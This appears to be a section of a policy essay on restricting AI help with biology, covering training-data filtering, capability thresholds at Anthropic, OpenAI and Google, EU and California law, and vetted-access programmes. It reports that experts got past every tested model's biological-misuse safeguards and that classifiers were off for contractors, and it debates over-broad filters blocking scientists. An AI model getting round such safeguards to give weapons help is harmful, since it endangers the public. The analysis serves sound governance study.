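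Open-weight developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, as Soice and colleagues proposed in 2023. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted later tampering much better than models whose developers added safeguards after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete because a model can still use information that a user supplies.

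Closed models are not secure either. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But they needed only 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours from another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer, so safeguards probably stop a larger share of novices than of experts.

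The institute argues that imperfect safeguards are useful because delay creates an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what models can do but attackers can't yet easily use those abilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner builds a policy on this idea. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Keeping a dangerous ability scarce permanently would therefore mean controlling more and more people and ever smaller computers. Toner would instead use the delay to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

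Preparing during the delay can save more lives than the delay alone. In the example, if four months of work reduced the death toll of any later attack by 10%, it would save another 100 expected lives every year. Governments could buy masks in that time, but they could hardly develop a new vaccine. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, it would save only the original 333 expected lives. Toner accepts that the delay may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

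### Precaution and the burden of proof

People who favour precaution point out that some mistakes are permanent. A company can loosen a filter next month, but nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a model's weights once people have copied them. This is a good reason to start with strict limits and relax them as evidence arrives.

The best reply to the precautionary argument is that restriction also does permanent harm, because a death caused by waiting for a treatment is as irreversible as a death in an attack. Precaution against epidemics is also a reason to help vaccine researchers, so it does not clearly favour blocking their questions. The precautionary argument is strongest for temporary restrictions that give developers time to learn more, and weak for keeping a broad filter indefinitely.

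Others put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on predicted harm, when it burdens people who are not responsible for that harm, and when it bypasses normal lawmaking. Blocking a biologist's access because someone else might build a weapon meets the first two conditions.

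This argument applies less strongly to a company's own filter than to a law, because customers can switch to another company. It applies fully to a ban on open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated such a ban and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes East African farmers who use a small model to diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal. A ban limited to the most powerful models might not affect these farmers, but it would affect researchers who need to inspect or adapt those models.

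Supporters of restriction reply that conclusive proof of an AI-assisted epidemic would come only after the epidemic. That is a fair objection to demanding proof of the whole chain, but companies should still provide evidence about the parts they can study, such as uplift and the available alternatives. A narrow filter that costs little to run also needs less evidence to justify it than one that stops a whole profession from using a model.

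### Freedom to learn and dangerous information

In most libraries, people can read about poisons without explaining why. Supporters of a freedom to learn think people should be able to ask a model about them in the same way. They object to treating curiosity as suspicious, even if the average user loses little from restrictions.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two US precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

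The encryption case suggests that officials can badly underestimate benefits that don't exist yet. The bomb-making law avoided punishing harmless readers by making guilt depend on intent, which usually can't be determined with a filter. But neither case involved a harm that could spread from person to person, so they aren't enough to decide what to do about biology.

Students and attackers can both open a textbook when a chatbot refuses them. Supporters of restriction often cite textbooks to argue that nobody loses the freedom to learn, but they also need to show that attackers depend on the model more than students do. That may be true, since a student can ask a teacher for help, while an attacker who did so would risk arousing suspicion.

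In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gives a more general reason for caution. An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard may come from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, or from a general idea that a capable person could develop. Pointing out which of many known possibilities is most promising also creates a hazard, which Bostrom calls an "attention hazard".

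Attention hazards weaken the argument that public information is harmless. An attacker has many options, so advice that narrows them down can help even if it reveals nothing secret. But attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A company that publishes a detailed list of blocked subjects might likewise help attackers decide what to look for.

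Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these hazards are, and thought the best response was often to do nothing. He described two opposite policies without choosing between them. One was to decide which areas of knowledge to promote and which to impede. The other was to defend free inquiry almost without exception, partly because exceptions might erode the habit of seeking and reporting the truth.

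Societies already make exceptions to free inquiry for patients' privacy and national security without abandoning it, though it is reasonable to worry that exceptions will erode it. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, which is a stronger reason for suspicion. A company that decides alone what to block, and sells access to what it blocks, should expect outsiders to ask for its reasons.

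### Other ways to stop an attack

Money and political effort spent on restricting access to AI might do more good elsewhere. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also reducing the damage that AI capabilities can do once they are widely available. For biology, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials.

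Such measures can make a filter less valuable. Suppose screening would stop 80% of the attacks in the example. Expected deaths from free access would fall from 1,000 to 200, so a filter that prevents half of them would save 100 lives instead of 500. If the filter also causes 200 deaths by slowing research, it would no longer be worth having once screening is in place. This assumes that screening works equally well against attackers the filter would stop and those it would miss.

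The best reply is that a company can switch on a filter on its own, while these other measures need laws, money and cooperation among many organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that the US government has been poor at this kind of work. DNA screening also does nothing about attacks that don't use synthetic DNA. Filters are more useful until other barriers are in place, but that is a reason to build those barriers quickly and then review the filters.

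### Is expected value the right test?

The *expected value* of a harm is its size multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is equivalent to 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would give up more to avoid the first, partly because a huge disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and governments. An analyst can include that extra damage in the expected value. The rest of the concern is a preference for avoiding the worst outcomes, even if the result is worse on average.

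The patients who would have benefited from blocked research are as impossible to identify as the people an epidemic would kill. This weakens another objection, that restrictions harm real people today while the victims of an attack are hypothetical. The objection holds only for the blocked researchers, who can be identified and can complain. Weighing one researcher's frustration against a million deaths makes the harm from restrictions look too small, but the danger also looks too small if an attack is treated only as an event that will probably never happen.

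Some philosophers also reject adding up small losses across many people and would instead compare what each person stands to lose. On this view, a death is more serious than a student's wasted hour, however many students waste an hour. But 500 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people is a yearly risk of about one in 16 million for each person, which many would accept for a useful service. The scientist whose project stops and a patient who might have been cured have stronger complaints than the student. Comparing individual losses therefore supports compensating or exempting those who lose most, even where a filter is justified overall.

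Expected-value estimates are least reliable when the harm is enormous and the probability is a guess. Bostrom argues that threats to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even when very unlikely. But under expected-value reasoning, a large enough imagined harm will justify almost any restriction, even if its probability is tiny.

Anyone who counts unlikely attacks should also count unlikely failures to stop a disease. Suppose, again using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance each year that natural epidemics kill a million people, and that restriction slows vaccine research enough to raise the toll by 5%. That adds 500 expected deaths a year, which cancels out the 500 that restriction prevented in the first example.

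Developers can make some decisions about what to block without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. They can rank questions by how much an answer would help an attacker compared with how much a refusal would hurt everyone else. Elementary biology belongs near the bottom of that list, since an attacker gains little from it and millions of people use it. Detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen more harmful belongs near the top. The likelihood of a catastrophe affects how far down the list developers should block, but it doesn't change the order much.

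## Release thresholds and different access for different users

AI companies release new models every few months and can't wait for experts to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, so they write *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company must protect it more strongly. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a threshold. If the results pass an alert level, they examine the risk more closely, with outside experts where needed. If a model reaches a critical threshold, they build and test safeguards and write a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google releases the model to outsiders only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case.

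### Novices and experts in the thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model crosses the new-weapons threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team, perhaps including recent PhDs, would otherwise have to recruit.

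OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. The next level, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do all the engineering itself if connected to the right equipment.

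A model reaches Google's critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" help that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't mention novices or experts. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Threshold | Who would get the help | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not specified |
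| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-funded teams with trained scientists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or a model working alone | Not specified |
| Google, critical and tracked | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe novices with some technical education, which some trial participants lacked. A trial with complete beginners may therefore understate how much a model would help the people these thresholds describe. Google's wording is about resources, so it could cover both a biologist working alone on a small budget and an untrained group with a little money.

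Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, criticizes OpenAI for not making clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's estimates, that could mean 2,000 people or all 20 million. Gupta and colleagues applied a more exact rule at Amazon, based on a gain of one tenth of the scale used to score written plans, but such a gain doesn't show how many more people could carry out an attack.

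Comparing each new model with the tools of 2021, or with no generative AI at all, shows how much small increases in capability have added up across releases. But a model can then cross a threshold without adding any marginal risk, if people can already get the same help from a competitor's model. Google therefore considers what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, they all end up with the standards of the least careful company.

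Anthropic cited a similar concern as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own. For known weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

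### Acting when the tests are inconclusive

Companies also need a rule for uncertain results. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, a model could keep the company's ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so uncertainty favoured stricter protection. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which had helped novices write much higher-scoring plans in a small trial. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but it could not rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. It therefore added classifiers and tighter security, a set of protections it calls *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3).

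*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, ETO AGORA's database entry for an earlier version of the policy, gives the company's reason for worrying about this group. A model that helped them could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and complete tasks for a user, and treated it as High. The month before, its head of safety systems had said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2026 it used the same reasoning in computer security, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

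Supporters of this standard can point to the speed of releases. A company that waited for a laboratory trial to show clear uplift would get the evidence long after the public had the model.

Critics can reply that almost any capable model meets the standard, because ruling out uplift is so difficult. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with or without a model. To show with reasonable confidence that the model doesn't double their success rate, researchers would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group. At the cost per participant of Hong and colleagues' trial, that would be about $7 million to $10 million. A company that tests 20 people can almost never rule out uplift, even when there is none. Sceptics such as Peppin and colleagues would also want to see a threat model first.

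How much this objection matters depends on what the safeguards block. Anthropic's narrow filters of 2025 were a small burden for most scientists, but the broad filter on Fable 5 made the same precaution far more burdensome. The standard would be easier to defend if a company said in advance how much uplift it would accept and what evidence would lead it to relax the safeguards.

Google reached a different conclusion about its own models. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that the models had not reached the critical level. She added that Google would not launch a model that reached that level unless appropriate safeguards were in place. The three companies use different thresholds and tests, so their announcements don't show whether Google's models are less capable in biology or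 its threshold is harder to reach.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce biological risks from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet this duty. The European Commission also draws on the code when assessing companies that have not signed it. But companies have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they report. They use different methods and comparison groups, so regulators find it hard to compare their results.

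California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The risks it covers include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law excludes information people can find in much the same form without an AI model, which makes marginal risk part of the legal definition. It does not specify how much uplift is too much or which questions a company must block. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

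The physician Céline Gounder (2026) objects in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked scientists whose work could have supported weapons development, and that no laws protect against such use. The claim about the law is too strong for Europe, where reducing the risk is a legal duty. It is more accurate for California, where a developer could probably comply by publishing weak thresholds and following them.

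### Sorting questions and sorting users

A company can use a threshold to decide when to restrict a model, but not which users to restrict. If companies can separate harmful questions from harmless ones, or scientists from everyone else, they can restrict a model while losing fewer of its benefits.

BioTIER's three sets are an attempt to sort the questions. SecureBio's researchers now repeat the test regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' scores hardly changed between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless questions to about 57%. That model still left more than two in five unanswered, so better sorting could help many people without anyone having to prove who they are.

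It can't help with BioTIER's middle set, where the right response depends on who is asking. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a plan from October 2024 to adjust safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they are and whether their work is beneficial. Its current policy includes classifier exemptions for trusted users, and its Life Sciences Verification Program is one way to get looser safeguards.

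The potential gain from vetting users is large. In the earlier example, a filter that always recognised the subject of a question blocked 5,000 scientists and ten attackers. Suppose a company then vets people and approves 80% of the scientists but only 5% of the attackers. About 4,000 scientists regain access, along with an average of 0.5 attackers. These rates are invented, and the attackers who pass may be unusually dangerous, because someone who can pass as a scientist may well have training and a laboratory. Attackers who fail can still try to get around the filter. Developers test their safeguards continually, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes, and have improved them, but people can still evade them.

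### How OpenAI's access programmes work

OpenAI has separate programmes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models and works as follows:

1. A person with authority to act for an organisation applies on its behalf.
2. OpenAI checks that person's identity and affiliation, and whether the research fits the institution's mission. It can ask for more documents before or after approval.
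3. The organisation confirms that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access.
4. Approved users can use the programme only for the work in the application. Possible uses include vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised science teaching.
5. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.
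6. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund. If somebody breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, the organisation generally has to cover OpenAI's costs.

On its *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, and applicants must complete a government ID check. Organisations may give access only to people with a defined, approved need.

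Approved users still face some limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a related scheme for selected institutions, lets models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but blocks help with weaponization. OpenAI also continues to monitor these users for abuse.

Most of these checks concern the organisation. OpenAI relies on the organisation to choose and supervise the people who use the model, and the organisation has a reason to take care because it may have to pay for their misconduct. That risk might also lead a university's lawyers to advise against applying.

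OpenAI has widened access to GPT-Rosalind in stages. It began with selected business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted biodefence developers and US government partners. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. In its biodefence strategy, OpenAI argues that advanced AI needs to strengthen societies' defences faster than it increases the risk. This is a good reason to approve vaccine and biodefence researchers early, although some of them also work closest to dangerous material.

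OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards. A company that counts vetting as a safeguard should test it like any other, but GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations have mostly covered standard public releases and have covered trusted access less consistently. Google's framework allows staff to skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Axios reports that Google also classes its expanded access for researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as low-risk. That classification may be right if the vetting is good, but approved users often get a less restricted version than the public does.

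An exemption can also grow without much scrutiny. Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The case shows how much use can occur without a safeguard that the public version has, although it involved contractors rather than outside scientists.

### Two proposals for managed access

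Specialised biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins, raise the same problem, and researchers have proposed more detailed schemes for them. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, Carter proposes stricter checks for more dangerous tools and tries to balance security with fair access. The framework is based partly on interviews with more than 20 experts.

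A University of Virginia academic explains in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that the NTI framework has four risk levels. A program that predicts how proteins interact might be at the lowest level, and anyone could use it without checks. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and on laboratory data about what those pathogens do would be at the highest. Its users would have to document their project and have institutional oversight. The checks also depend on how users get access, because a developer that keeps a tool on its own servers may be able to serve more people safely than one that publishes the weights.

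In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that a company should also ask whether it trusts the person designing a new protein, because nobody can yet predict reliably whether the protein is dangerous. They borrow from the rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments.

Under their proposal, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and vouches for the project. Software then checks the tool's output for similarities to known pathogens or harmful functions. A vaccine researcher who designs something resembling an influenza protein would trigger a review and probably be allowed to continue. Someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would be questioned more closely about the same design. The company providing the tool would also look for suspicious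 patterns over time, but a person would have to review the case before it suspended anyone.

Feldman and colleagues rely heavily on penalties. A researcher who lied about a project would lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for such people could lose it for everyone. Companies would share a list of excluded users so that somebody banned from one tool could not move to another. This would make bans much more effective, but a researcher banned by mistake could lose every major tool at once.

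A company could combine the two proposals by using NTI's levels to decide which tools need the checks that Feldman and colleagues describe. Neither proposal transfers easily to chatbots. A protein-design program has a limited group of users, most of whom need a laboratory to use the results. Feldman and colleagues distinguish such tools from popular language models, which much of the public can use for legitimate purposes. Universities could not realistically vouch for everyone with a biology question, so a chatbot would have to limit these checks to a small set of subjects.

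The checks also take money and effort. Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience for scientists who already need approval for grants and laboratory work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes greater difficulties for the people who build the tools. Academic promotion committees reward researchers for publishing their code and model weights, but most would not give similar credit for running a restricted service, which is also expensive to maintain. Carter recommends that funders provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, which would solve the problem of expense but not the lack of career credit.

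### Who gets left out and who gets through

A school pupil could not join OpenAI's programme alone. Supervised science teaching is an approved use, so a school could apply, but few schools have someone in charge of insider threats. Pupils need a filter that recognises school biology, and should rarely need special access. A curious pupil might ask whether virus infection changes the acidity inside cells, but a virologist reports in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that the system blocked this question.

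An independent biologist may have a real need for access but no organisation to apply through. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor such a person and take responsibility for vetting and supervising them. Institutions would have little reason to sponsor a stranger, since any misuse would damage their reputation. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal as a possible sign of risk, although it may only mean that nobody at the institution knows the applicant.

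Companies could check individuals directly. In the same forum thread, a US doctoral student in immunology who works from a personal account proposes a yearly review of each applicant's background, academic records and publications. Such a review would help many genuine scientists but would not replace the supervision and reporting that OpenAI expects from an organisation. A company could compensate by unlocking fewer subjects for individuals and monitoring their accounts more closely.

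A scientist in a country with few recognised institutions may not get access even with an employer. The virologist in the thread works in Taiwan and pays for a personal account because the university has no institutional one. In July 2026 a user wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that trusted access seemed to be available only in the United States or hard for individuals to get. These complaints come from unverified users and can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI has since opened GPT-Rosalind worldwide, but that doesn't help a researcher whose university can't afford it or can't meet the conditions.

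"Know Your Scientist" could make this inequality worse. Feldman and colleagues propose that companies judge an institution partly by whether it has a biosafety committee, receives federal research funding or already has a relationship with the company. American universities can show these things most easily. Carter asks for clear, consistently applied criteria for legitimate users. A foreign laboratory would then at least know what it had to prove, but the company would still need staff who could judge unfamiliar institutions and documents.

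Vetted scientists with bad intentions are the hardest case, because the qualifications that earn them access also make them more capable of an attack. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, would probably have passed an identity check. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic's September cases also involved working scientists, whom the company blocked. Monitoring works best when someone's activity doesn't match their approved project, but a scientist with permission to study a dangerous virus could ask many harmful questions without obviously departing from it.

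Penalties are unlikely to stop someone who is willing to lose their career, and a company can revoke access only after it notices a problem. The company can limit the damage beforehand by unlocking only what a project needs and still blocking help with weapons, even for approved users. A scientist who already knows how to make a weapon may not need that help, so laboratories would still have to control who can handle dangerous pathogens.
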